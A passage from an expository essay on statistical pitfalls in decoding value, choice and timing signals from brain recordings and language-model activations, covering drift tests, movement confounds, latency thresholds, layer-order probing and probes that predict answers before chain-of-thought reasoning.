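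In simulations, this test reduced the share of random-walk neurons misidentified as action-value neurons to the chance level of about 10%. It also identified fewer of the true action-value neurons, 29% instead of 42%. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then applied it to 214 neurons that another group had recorded from two parts of the rat basal ganglia. With the standard regression, 32% of the recordings seemed to encode action value. With session permutation, 3.6% did, compared with about 2% expected by chance at the threshold they used.

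Other tests replace different parts of the data:

| Test | What the researcher replaces | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | The order of the trials | Independent trials |
| Session permutation | The variable, with its values from other sessions | Many comparable sessions |
| Pseudosession | The variable, by running the process that generated it again | A known random process, or a good model of behaviour |
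| Time shift | The alignment of activity and variable | One series whose statistics stay constant |
| Phase randomisation | The activity, with artificial activity that fluctuates as much | Activity whose statistics stay constant |

Pseudosessions are the simplest choice when the experimenter generated the variable at random, for example by drawing the order of the blocks. The researcher draws new orders by the same rules and checks how often they fit the neural activity as well as the real order does.

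A time-shift test may work for a variable that nobody randomised, such as an animal's spontaneous behaviour. In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, Harris (2020) shifts one series against the other by up to N steps in each direction. With N = 99 there are 199 alignments, and the unshifted one must rank among the top five to be significant at the 5% level. In the cryptocurrency data, Meijer found that 41.5% of neurons were still significant with shuffling, compared with 5.6% with session permutation and 4.2% with a time-shift test.

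Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest avoiding the problem with a better experimental design, which mixes the reward probabilities from trial to trial and marks each pair of probabilities with its own colour. The animal learns what each colour means, and the researcher then regresses late activity on the true probabilities, which don't drift because their order is random. In simulations, this method classified 59% of action-value neurons as representing action value, but only 8.5% of random-walk neurons. The regression has to use the true probabilities because values estimated from the animal's choices still change slowly in this design.

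### When a neuron tracks policy instead of value

A neuron that passes a drift test does have some relation to the task, but it may encode something other than action value. One candidate is policy, the probability of choosing each action. An animal can learn a good policy without computing any values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that stores a single number W:

Pr(action 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−W))  
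change in W = α(2R − 1)(a − Pr(action 1))

Here a is 1 if the learner chose action 1 and 0 if it chose action 2. The learner becomes more likely to repeat its last action if it was rewarded and less likely if it wasn't. W does not represent how much reward to expect from either action, so this learner, like System B earlier, chooses without valuing its options. It still learns to prefer the better action, and researchers can fit Q-learning to its behaviour and obtain plausible-looking values for Q₁ and Q₂.

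They then simulated neurons that encoded only this learner's policy. The standard test labelled 38% of them as action-value neurons, about four times as many as expected by chance. Another 14% correlated significantly with both values in opposite directions, as policy neurons should.

The mistake is to treat a nonsignificant correlation as zero. Policy depends on the difference between the fitted values, so a policy neuron should correlate positively with one and negatively with the other. Suppose a neuron's t-values average 1.5 and −1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each then has about a 31% chance of passing the threshold of ±2. If the errors are independent, both pass 10% of the time and exactly one passes 43% of the time. The neuron is therefore about four times as likely to look like an action-value neuron as like a policy neuron, even though it relates equally strongly to both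 values.

Adding the animal's choice to the regression reduced the share of misclassified policy neurons only from 38% to 36%, because policy is a probability and a single choice is a noisy measure of it.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's solution uses the sum of the two values as well as their difference:

cov(Q₁ + Q₂, Q₁ − Q₂) = var(Q₁) − var(Q₂)

If the two values have the same variance, their sum is uncorrelated with their difference. A policy neuron should then correlate only with the difference, a neuron that encodes state value (how good the situation is overall) only with the sum, and an action-value neuron with both. In a simulated experiment with mixed trials, 32% of action-value neurons passed both tests, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of random-walk neurons.

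A neuron might still respond to aQ₁ + bQ₂ for any a and b, or to the ratio of the values, and the researcher has to decide which of these count as encoding an action value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein acknowledge that no analysis can exclude every alternative. They claim only that the evidence had not shown action values in the striatum, not that the striatum lacks them.

### The reply from Shin and colleagues

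In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed their earlier recordings, including some from studies that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had criticised. Most of the data came from 27 rats that chose between the two arms of a maze for water. The recordings covered three parts of the striatum, four areas of the frontal cortex (including the orbitofrontal cortex) and the hippocampus.

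They used four tests: session permutation, pseudosessions and two versions of phase randomisation. Phase randomisation treats a neuron's activity as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its size, which produces an artificial neuron that fluctuates as much as the real one but at different times. The second version also preserves the real neuron's distribution of spike counts. On simulated neurons that drifted but encoded nothing, all four tests gave about the expected 5% false positives, whereas ordinary regression gave more than 10%.

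Action-value signals remained significant in every area except the dorsolateral striatum on the pseudosession test and both phase-randomisation tests. There were fewer action-value neurons under session permutation, but still more than chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. Chosen-value signals were significant in all areas on all four tests.

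Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation is too strict for their experiment. The better side switched at the start of every block, and blocks were always about 40 trials long. Action values in any two sessions were therefore either similar or roughly mirror images, depending on whether the sessions began with the same better side. A neuron that tracks value will also correlate with the values from other sessions, so its correlation with the values from its own session does not stand out. Pseudosessions have the same problem because they keep the same block structure.

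This is a reasonable objection, but the check on phase randomisation is only partly reassuring, because the simulated neurons lost about 90% of any deviation within ten trials, while Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein were concerned with drift over tens of trials. The choice of simulation can affect whether a correction appears to work. For example, including a neuron's activity on previous trials in the regression removed the excess false positives in Shin and colleagues' simulations but not in those with random-walk neurons. Session permutation doesn't rely on a model of how neurons drift, so the areas that passed it provide the strongest evidence in the reply.

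On policy, Shin and colleagues found that the signals were mixed. Of the neurons that responded to an action value, 26% to 63%, depending on the area, also responded to the sum of the values, and 13% to 43% to the difference. Few responded to action value alone. The sum was the stronger signal in all the rat areas, while the difference was stronger in the monkey prefrontal cortex, which they also analysed. They suggest that individual neurons combine these variables in varying proportions.

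This kind of mixture creates a problem for decoders in particular, because

Q₁ = ½[(Q₁ + Q₂) + (Q₁ − Q₂)]

Suppose half the neurons in an area track the sum of the two action values and the other half track the difference. The first half might reflect how rewarding the session has been lately, while the second half encode policy. A linear decoder can add the two signals and recover Q₁ perfectly, although no neuron in the area encodes it. Both action values can therefore be decoded well from an area that represents only the overall rate of reward and a tendency to choose one side.

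### Predicting free choices before awareness

Earlier choices can also be a hidden correlate. For *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues asked people in an fMRI scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt like it. A new letter appeared on a screen every half-second, and participants reported which one they had seen when they decided. In most trials, they reported deciding within a second of the button press.

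The researchers trained decoders on local patterns of brain activity at different times before the press. The decoders predicted the choice about 60% of the time from signals recorded in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, seven seconds before the reported decision. Because the blood response that fMRI measures lags behind neural activity, the researchers estimated that the predictive activity began up to ten seconds before the decision. They concluded that unconscious activity had begun to shape the choice long before people were aware of deciding.

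In *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, Lages and Jaworska (2012) repeated the task without a scanner and trained a classifier to predict each choice from the previous one alone. For the 12 participants who met the original study's requirement of balanced left and right presses, the classifier was correct 61.6% of the time, about as often as the brain decoder. For 19 participants, including those with less balanced choices, accuracy was 55.4%, not significantly better than chance. In a second task, in which people chose freely between adding and subtracting, accuracy was 64.1%.

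People who try to behave randomly tend to switch too often, and so did the participants in the original experiment. Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, found that a participant's previous choice predicted the next one with 64% accuracy. If the frontopolar cortex still held a trace of the last button press, a decoder could use that trace to predict the next press without detecting any early decision.

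Lages and Jaworska said that their results were not enough to dismiss the original finding. If the decoder relied on a trace of the previous choice, it should decode that choice better than the upcoming one. The original team tested this in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014). They retrained the decoders with the labels moved back by one trial and could not decode the previous choice.

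A rough calculation shows why this is convincing. Suppose that a region lets a decoder identify the previous choice with accuracy q, and that the previous choice predicts the next with 64% accuracy. If the decoder has no other information, its accuracy for the next choice is

0.64q + 0.36(1 − q)

To reach 60%, q would have to be about 86%, but the researchers found nothing above chance. The comparison is approximate because the brain decoders used activity averaged over several trials. Still, a leftover trace of the last choice is an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't show that people had already decided, because a decoder could reach 60% by detecting a slight leaning to one side that they often overrode.

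### Movement as a hidden correlate

Animals fidget while making decisions, and their fidgeting can reveal what they are about to do. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues analysed recordings from more than 50,000 neurons in mice in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* (2025). The mice heard high or low tones, waited 1.2 seconds, and licked to the left or right depending on the pitch. High-speed cameras filmed their faces and paws.

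The researchers trained a decoder to predict the choice from the video alone. They scored it by how often it ranked a random trial of one type above a random trial of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the tones, it scored 0.51. From midway through the tones to the end of the wait, it scored 0.66, even though the mice were not yet supposed to lick. The results varied a great deal between mice. Some moved their jaws or paws in a characteristic way before licking to one side, while the movements of others revealed little about their choice.

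During the wait, a neuron that responds to jaw movement can look like a neuron that encodes the upcoming choice. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues used the trials on which the video decoder was wrong. Suppose a mouse licks left after moving as it usually does before licking right. A neuron that encodes choice should respond as it does on other left trials, and one that encodes movement should respond as it does on right trials.

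Every region contained both kinds of neuron side by side. In the anterolateral motor cortex, which is essential for this task, choice neurons outnumbered movement neurons by 4.8 to 1. In the medulla, which controls movements of the face and mouth, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1. Much of the choice signal in the cortex was therefore separate from the movements on film. But the cameras couldn't capture some things, such as posture and movements of the hind legs, and some of the apparent choice neurons may respond to those.

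Value can also be confused with movement. An animal that expects a large reward may lick more or lean towards the spout, and a decoder trained on value could pick up activity related to those movements. By filming the animal, researchers can check whether neural activity predicts value better than movement alone does. Neural activity, value and movement may all drift, so this comparison also needs a test that accounts for drift. *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (2021) describes a way to test whether one series predicts another beyond the effect of a third, by comparing data from the same session with data from different sessions.

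### The same problems in language models

Drift is less of a concern in language models. If the weights are fixed and each prompt starts a new context, processing one prompt has no effect on the next. Within a long conversation, however, earlier turns affect later ones, so a series of choices can drift much as an animal's do. Even separate prompts may not be independent, because researchers often generate many of them from a few templates. *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, a post on LessWrong, lists independent observations among the assumptions of significance tests.

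Suppose a researcher writes 50 tasks, phrases each in 20 ways, and looks for activations that correlate with how much the model prefers each task. This gives 1,000 prompts but only 50 tasks. An irrelevant feature that depends only on the task, such as whether it mentions food, will typically correlate with preference by chance at about 0.14, positively or negatively. If the researcher treats the 1,000 prompts as independent, the significance threshold is about 0.06, so roughly two-thirds of such features would appear significant.

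Splitting the prompts at random into training and test sets hides the problem, because nearly every task then appears in both, and a probe can score well by memorising each task's label. A probe can also learn the template. If the researcher happened to phrase most of the appealing tasks as questions and most of the tedious ones as commands, a probe could score well by detecting question marks, even on test prompts, as long as they were phrased the same way.

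The remedies resemble those for brains. Researchers can hold out whole tasks and whole templates from the training set, much as they would hold out whole blocks of trials. They can estimate chance performance with a control task that assigns one false preference to all 20 versions of each task. This preserves the dependence between prompts, as session permutation preserves drift. They can also separate preference from wording by using prompts that phrase an appealing task as a command, as the misleading videos separated choice from movement.

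The chain-of-thought study described earlier controlled for position by shuffling labels among states at the same position. Its probes clearly beat probes trained on the shuffled labels, so position could not account for all of their success. But this control rules out only the correlated variable that the researchers held fixed.

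## Reading order from time and from layers

If a system computes value and then uses it to choose, the value signal has to appear before the choice signal. Researchers often check this by comparing when, or in which layer, a decoder first succeeds for each variable. This comparison can mislead even if both signals are real and the decoder does no computing of its own.

Suppose two signals begin at the same moment. One grows by 0.04 noise units per millisecond and the other by 0.02, where a noise unit is the standard deviation of the random error in the measurement. A researcher counts a signal as present once it reaches 2 noise units:

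time found = true start + threshold / growth rate

A researcher who finds a stronger signal at 50 ms and a weaker one at 100 ms may conclude that the first feeds the second.

A difference in strength can even reverse the apparent order of two signals. If the weak signal starts 30 ms before the strong one, the researcher still detects the weak signal at 100 ms and the strong one at 80 ms. Averaging over four times as many trials halves the noise and so doubles both growth rates, which restores the correct order, with the weak signal detected at 50 ms and the strong one at 55 ms. Recording more neurons has a similar effect, so one region can seem to lead another because the electrodes recorded more of its neurons.

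A lower threshold brings onset estimates closer to the signal's true start, but noise crosses it more often. At a 5% significance level, testing ten independent time windows before the signal begins gives a 40% chance of at least one false onset.

Smoothing adds another error. To reduce noise, researchers often count spikes in a window that slides along the trial. Suppose the window is 200 ms wide and centred on the time it stands for. Two signals switch on together at time 0, with heights of 10 and 2.5 noise units after smoothing. The strong signal reaches the threshold of 2 when it fills a fifth of the window, but the weak one must fill four-fifths. The researcher therefore dates the strong signal 60 ms too early and the weak one 60 ms too late.

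### What averaging over trials hides

A neuron that fires 20 spikes per second produces an average of one spike every 50 ms, so it is hard to tell from a single trial when its firing rate changed. Researchers usually average over many trials, but this can change the apparent shape of the signal.

If a neuron jumps from 10 to 30 spikes per second at a random moment between 200 and 600 ms after a stimulus, its average rate across trials climbs in a straight line, even though the rate never ramps on any single trial. By 300 ms the neuron has jumped on a quarter of trials, so the average is 15 spikes per second. The average reaches 20 by 400 ms and 25 by 500 ms. It starts to climb at 200 ms, when the earliest jumps occur, but the typical jump comes at 400 ms.

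This possibility led to a long dispute about the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where average activity ramps up while a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving. Many neuroscientists took the ramp as a sign that the neurons gradually accumulate evidence for a decision. Latimer and colleagues challenged this in 2015 by fitting two models to the spikes on single trials, one in which the firing rate drifts towards a bound and one in which it jumps once. The jump model fitted about three-quarters of the choice-selective neurons better, and the jumps it inferred carried more information about the monkey's choice than spike counts did.

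Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) replied in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”* that this conclusion depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence. They also argued that the jump model explained existing data less well than accumulation did.

Comparing models on single trials requires care. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* describes a similar attempt with dopamine signals, in which a ramp was the better fit for about half the trials and a step for the other half. It also cites evidence that different sampling assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about artificial data for which the correct answer is known.

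Recording many similar neurons at once reduces the problem. If a hundred neurons each fire one spike in 50 ms, the total count is about 100, with a random error of about 10. This was hard to do in LIP because neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field are scattered through the area (*Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*). Once researchers could record enough of them together, they found gradual, noisy drift on single trials (*Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*). This favours accumulation by the population, but individual neurons may still jump. In the model in *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making*, they jump while the population ramps.

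Averaging across trials can also hide differences between two areas. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* compares LIP with the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements and receives signals from LIP. In both areas, average activity depended on the strength and direction of the motion and predicted the choice, but the dynamics differed on single trials.

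A claim about stages requires the order to hold on individual trials. Suppose a value signal appears at a random time between 200 and 600 ms, and a choice signal appears independently at a random time between 300 and 700 ms. Value leads by 100 ms on average, but choice comes first on 28% of trials, and on those trials the value signal cannot have produced the choice signal.

### The International Brain Laboratory's map

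Comparing latencies across studies is difficult because laboratories use different tasks and analyses. The International Brain Laboratory avoided this problem by having 12 laboratories record from 139 mice that performed the same task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 279 brain areas.

On each trial a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The patch varied in contrast and was sometimes invisible. Trials came in blocks of 20 to 100, with the patch appearing on one side in 80% of a block's trials and the favoured side switching between blocks. A mouse that had noticed this pattern could make a good guess without seeing the patch.

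To measure latency, the researchers treated the average activity of all the neurons in a region as a point that moves through a space with one dimension per neuron. They computed the distance d(t) between the path for left patches and the path for right patches, and took the latency to be the first time at which

d(t) = d_min + 0.7 × (d_max − d_min)

where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest distances in the time window.

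| Region | Latency for the side of the patch (ms) |
|---|---|
| Lateral geniculate nucleus (visual thalamus) | 34 |
| Primary visual cortex | 42 |
| Lateral posterior nucleus (visual thalamus) | 42 |
| Posteromedial visual area | 57 |
| Anteromedial visual area | 78 |
| Several midbrain and hindbrain regions | 100–120 |

Because each region has its own threshold, a strong signal no longer seems early just because it is strong. If signals that grow at 0.04 and 0.02 units per millisecond both level off at 100 ms, both get a latency of 70 ms. But the measure still depends on the shape of the response. If two responses start together and climb steadily, one peaking at 50 ms and the other at 150 ms, their latencies are 35 and 105 ms. In the recordings, responses in the classical visual areas were brief and those in the midbrain and hindbrain ramped up slowly, so some of the gap in the table may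 come from shape. The sequence within the visual system is easier to trust because it agrees with the known anatomy of the pathway.

In a separate analysis, Meshulam and colleagues decoded each variable from spike counts with regularised regression. They used the first 100 ms after the patch appeared to decode its side, and the last 100 ms before the wheel moved to decode the choice. They could decode the side from many regions and the choice from even more. But they warn that this analysis does not separate the stimulus from the choice. The mice were correct on 81% of trials, so a perfect decoder could identify the side of the patch 81% of the time from a region that represented only the choice.

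To separate the side of the patch from the upcoming choice, the researchers compared trials that differed in only one variable, for example left and right choices with the patch on the same side and in the same kind of block. By this stricter test, 0.5% of neurons responded to the side of the patch and 4% to the choice. Choice neurons were most common in the hindbrain, cerebellum, midbrain and thalamus. But some of the earliest choice signals emerged almost simultaneously in a nucleus of the thalamus and in visual areas of the cortex, which makes it hard to find a single region where the choice arises before it spreads to the rest of the brain.

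The blocks cause a further problem for timing. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, used activity that ended 100 ms before the patch appeared to decode which side a mouse should expect it on, given the trials so far. They succeeded in about 30% of 242 regions, including the visual thalamus and the primary visual cortex. A decoder trained on the side of the patch could therefore score above chance in these regions before the patch appeared.

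Findling and colleagues tested whether past activity in one brain region helped predict activity in another. They found that information about expectations flowed in both directions between the cortex and the structures below it, and that higher areas also sent such information back to the primary visual cortex. Because of this feedback, a region's place in the anatomical pathway doesn't determine the order of its signals. A variable that appears in the visual cortex at 150 ms may have come from the eyes, or from a region that had already processed it.

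### A choice signal before the second offer

In experiments on value, researchers can control timing by showing the options one after the other. In *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons* (Strait, Sleezer and Hayden, 2015), two monkeys chose between gambles for water. The first gamble appeared for 400 ms, and the second came one second after the first. The researchers recorded 124 neurons in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum. They compared these with 156 neurons from an earlier study of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobe.

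A decoder could use ventral striatum activity from 240 to 740 ms after the first gamble appeared to predict which gamble the monkey would eventually choose. The second gamble appeared well after this window, so the signal cannot be the result of comparing the two.

The simplest explanation is that the decoder picked up the value of the first gamble. Suppose that both values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the monkey always takes the better gamble. If the first is worth v, the monkey chooses it with probability v. A decoder that uses only v does best by predicting "first" whenever v is above 0.5, which is right on 75% of trials. The two monkeys actually chose the gamble with the higher expected value only 83% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the values, the decoder's accuracy would fall to about 66%, which is still well above chance.

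Other explanations are possible. A monkey might compare the first gamble with the one it expects next and form a provisional preference, or begin the trial leaning towards whichever gamble comes first. Strait and colleagues removed the effects of the gamble's value, probability and reward size from each neuron's firing rate. The remaining variation in firing still predicted the choice in 9% of neurons, slightly more than chance. They suggest that the neurons represent value with some random variation, which influences the choice. But the outcome of the previous trial also affected 28% of the neurons during this period, so a lingering effect of that trial could have influenced both the firing and the choice.

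Strait and colleagues point out that the early signal was brief and could be statistical noise. Their better evidence of a comparison comes later. While the second gamble was first on display, about as many neurons tracked the value of the gamble the monkey would reject as the value of the one it would choose. By the last 500 ms of that period, 15% tracked the chosen gamble's value and 6.5%, close to chance, tracked the rejected gamble's value.

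They also found that choice signals appeared sooner in the ventral striatum than in the prefrontal cortex (240 ms and 316 ms after the first gamble). This difference may partly reflect signal strength, because choice signals were somewhat more common in the striatum and a stronger signal crosses any fixed threshold sooner. The two areas did not differ significantly in how soon neurons responded to the first gamble's value (79 and 76 ms). Disrupting a region with light pulses at different moments in the trial would test more directly when its signals matter.

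### Testing a decoder at other times

So far, each decoder has been tested at the same time point it was trained on. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, recommend also testing it at every other time point, a method they call temporal generalisation. The researcher trains a decoder on activity at time t, tests it at time t′, and repeats this for every pair of times. The scores form a square grid, with ordinary decoding along the diagonal.

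If decoders work only near the time point they were trained on, high scores form a narrow diagonal band, which means that the variable remains available while the activity pattern that carries it changes. If a decoder trained on any time point works at all the others, high scores fill a square, which means that the pattern is stable. Scores below chance away from the diagonal mean that the pattern has reversed.

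It is tempting to read a diagonal band as a chain of processing stages, each of which passes its result to the next. But a system can produce one without computing anything new. Let two neurons carry the same value v throughout a trial:

x₁ = v cos(ωt)  
x₂ = v sin(ωt)

The best decoder at time t has weights cos(ωt) and sin(ωt), and recovers v exactly. Applied at time t′, the same decoder outputs v cos(ω(t′ − t)). If the cycle takes 400 ms, this output is zero when t′ is 100 ms after t, and −v when it is 200 ms after. The grid shows a diagonal band with reversals on either side, although v is the only variable in the system.

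A square is just as ambiguous. One group of neurons might hold an option's value steady for the whole trial while others use it to compute a comparison and then a choice. The decoder for value would work at every moment but would not reveal these two steps. A wide smoothing window or events that happen at different times on different trials can also make a narrow band look more like a square.

The grid shows whether a single fixed set of weights could extract the variable at two different times. This matters if the region that receives the signal reads it in a fixed way. In the ventral striatum, for example, neurons that fired more when a valuable first gamble appeared also tended to fire more when a valuable second gamble appeared (the correlation between the two sets of coefficients was 0.64). A decoder trained on the first gamble's value would therefore tend to follow the second gamble's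 value one second later. Its weights seem to capture the value of whatever is currently on offer, which a researcher could not tell from testing it at only one time.

### Order across layers

Layers avoid several of these problems. When a transformer processes a token, layer 10 always works on the output of layer 9, and nothing flows back within that pass. Researchers also don't need to average over trials or smooth over time. But thresholds are still a problem, because the first layer at which a probe reaches a given score depends on how strongly the layer represents the variable and on how good the probe is. The model may also still compute each variable separately from the input, with one taking more layers than the other.

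The best-known claim about order across layers comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). Older language software labelled parts of speech first, then worked out the grammar, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues probed BERT for each kind of information and reported that they emerged across its layers in the same order.

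They used two measures. For the first, a probe received a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights s, which sum to 1:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × s(ℓ)

For the second, they trained a series of probes, each of which could use one more layer than the last, and recorded the improvement Δ(ℓ) that layer ℓ brought:

expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

In the 24-layer version of BERT, the expected layer was about 3.4 for parts of speech and 9.5 for expressions that refer to the same thing. These are averages over many sentences, and the order sometimes differed in individual ones. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", the decoded label for "Toronto" changed from place to team only after the role of the verb could be decoded.

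An average layer can also hide how a task develops. Suppose probes for one task gain 10 points at layer 2 and 2 more at layer 20. The expected layer is (10 × 2 + 2 × 20) / 12 = 5. If probes for a second task gain only at layer 4, the second task appears to come earlier, even though most of the information for the first was available by layer 2.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence for a pipeline in BERT and concluded that it did not clearly support one. They built a probe called GridLoc, which also accounts for each token's position in the sentence, and checked how results varied with the random seed and the stage of the probe's training. They found stronger regularities than the order of layers, and doubted that depth was the best way to explain how BERT works. On their account, BERT does encode linguistic structure, but researchers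 cannot assume that it finishes processing grammar before it starts on meaning.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2024) bases its account of stages on interventions instead of probes. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from language models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and the main exceptions were changes at the very beginning and end of the network. From this and other experiments, they proposed four stages. The model first combines neighbouring tokens into larger units such as words, then builds features of the text, then begins to favour particular next tokens, and in the last layers sharpens that prediction.

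Swapping two neighbouring layers usually does no serious damage, which suggests that they do overlapping work, each adding a little to the residual stream, rather than each depending on a finished result from the layer before. If a probe finds value at layer 14 and choice at layer 15, that is therefore weak evidence of two steps, while a gap of ten layers is more informative. Lad and colleagues' stages are also much broader than a computational stage as defined here. They describe kinds of processing, each spread over many layers, and do not identify a variable that one step produces and another uses. Even for a single variable, probes and activation patching sometimes point to different layers.

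### Answers that appear before the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. They produce it one token at a time, and the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. If a probe can predict the final answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt, the information it uses was present before the model wrote any reasoning.

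*MicroLens* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-4B. To answer the question, the model had to identify the country a landmark is in and then name that country's capital. A lens, which translates activations into the words they favour, ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 25 of 34, before the model had written "Australia". The landmark was outside Canberra, so the lens could not simply have read out the landmark's city.

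Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this more widely, with five models and four sets of yes-or-no questions. They trained linear probes on the last token before the reasoning and measured how well these predicted the answer the model went on to give. They used the AUC, the same ranking score as for the mouse videos, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the five models, their results are:

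| Task | AUC before reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Judging sports statements | 0.910 | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 |

The answer was easiest to predict on the two tasks where reasoning hardly helped. Cox and colleagues conclude that on logical deduction the models mostly compute the answer while they reason. This is plausible, but the pattern does not hold when the models are compared on that task. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, and also had the highest AUC, 0.878. The smaller Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC, 0.688. Perhaps its answers were erratic, which would make them hard to predict at any stage.

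Harder tasks give clearer evidence. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models throughout their reasoning on 12 tasks. One was parity, where the model must say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. While the model was counting, the probes' accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, and it passed 90% only after the model had counted the last digit. On easier questions, the probes detected an early signal, which Xu and colleagues describe as a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan for reaching it.

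The apparent timing also depends on the decoder. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Linear probes on a single token stayed near chance, but on MMLU, a set of fairly easy multiple-choice questions, probes that could combine many tokens predicted the final answer from early in the reasoning. A researcher using only single-token probes would have dated the answer much later.

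Boppana and colleagues compared the probes with a second language model that read the reasoning and reported when the text pointed to an answer. On MMLU, the probes identified the answer much earlier than the second model did. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both began close to chance and improved together, which suggests that the probed models needed the reasoning to find the answer.

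Decodability doesn't always rise steadily. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search function. The probes reached an AUC above 0.9 before the model began to reason, became less accurate soon after it began, and recovered by the end. Each position had its own probe, so the dip does not come from applying a decoder trained on one position's format to another's. The model may have been reconsidering. But it can still use its activations at earlier tokens, so the information may have been missing only from the current token's activations.

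A probe that appears to decode the final answer in the middle of a model's reasoning can also be picking up the next word. A model that compares several candidate answers has to name them, and just before it writes each name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two by testing probes just before a model wrote a candidate that it would later reject. In Qwen3.5-4B, on artificial logic puzzles, a probe for the upcoming name was 97% accurate, while a probe for the final answer was 22% accurate, barely above the 19% expected by chance.

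Han and colleagues then found the opposite with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, where the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate, even before any of the options had appeared in the model's output. On questions the model got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was tracking the answer the model would give rather than the correct one. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so they cannot tell which difference reversed the result.

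A model can reasonably be said to have settled on its answer when nothing it might still write would change that answer. Prediction alone cannot establish this. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering "yes" on half the questions and a 90% chance of answering "no" on the other half, depending on how its reasoning goes. A probe that decodes these probabilities perfectly would have an AUC of 0.9, even though every answer could still change. Generating several answers to the same prompt would show how often they differ.

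An AUC of 0.996 allows little such variation, but it applies only when the model writes its usual reasoning. Cox and colleagues also replaced correct reasoning with mistaken reasoning that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, where the probes had been almost perfect, this changed more than half of the answers in every model. A model can therefore lean strongly toward one answer to an easy question before it reasons and still give a different one. The early signal resembles the one in the ventral striatum, where the value of the first gamble could predict a choice that the monkey had not yet made.

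The answer a probe reads may also differ from the one the model gives. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports that activations from a model's written reasoning about an arithmetic problem could produce the correct answer when inserted into a run without reasoning, even if the reasoning had led to a wrong one.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much each written step affects the answer. On one set of arithmetic problems, this effect had disappeared by about the fifth of six steps. The models' internal representation of the task remained stable after that point, so a probe could still read information that no longer affected the answer.

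## Testing use in brains by silencing and stimulation

A signal can be real, correctly identified and early enough to affect what an animal does, yet have no effect on it. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) points out that some neurons may carry information that later processing doesn't use. For example, neurons in the visual cortex respond consistently to certain mismatched images in the two eyes, even though these images produce no coherent impression of depth. Researchers have to interfere with a signal to find out whether later processing uses it.

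The evidence is clearest for perceptual decisions, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, because the experimenter controls the motion and knows the right answer. By contrast, researchers who stimulate or silence the orbitofrontal cortex have to infer the value of each option from the subject's choices.

In stimulation, a researcher adds activity by passing a small current through an electrode, then checks whether choices shift towards whatever the nearby neurons respond to. If they do, later processing can act on signals from that site. Silencing removes activity with light or a drug such as muscimol. If performance suffers, the animal normally depends on the site. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (Fetsch, Odean and colleagues, 2018) describes stimulation and silencing as tests of sufficiency and necessity, respectively. Both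 can mislead, because current can excite connected areas, and silencing one area can disturb another that relies on it.

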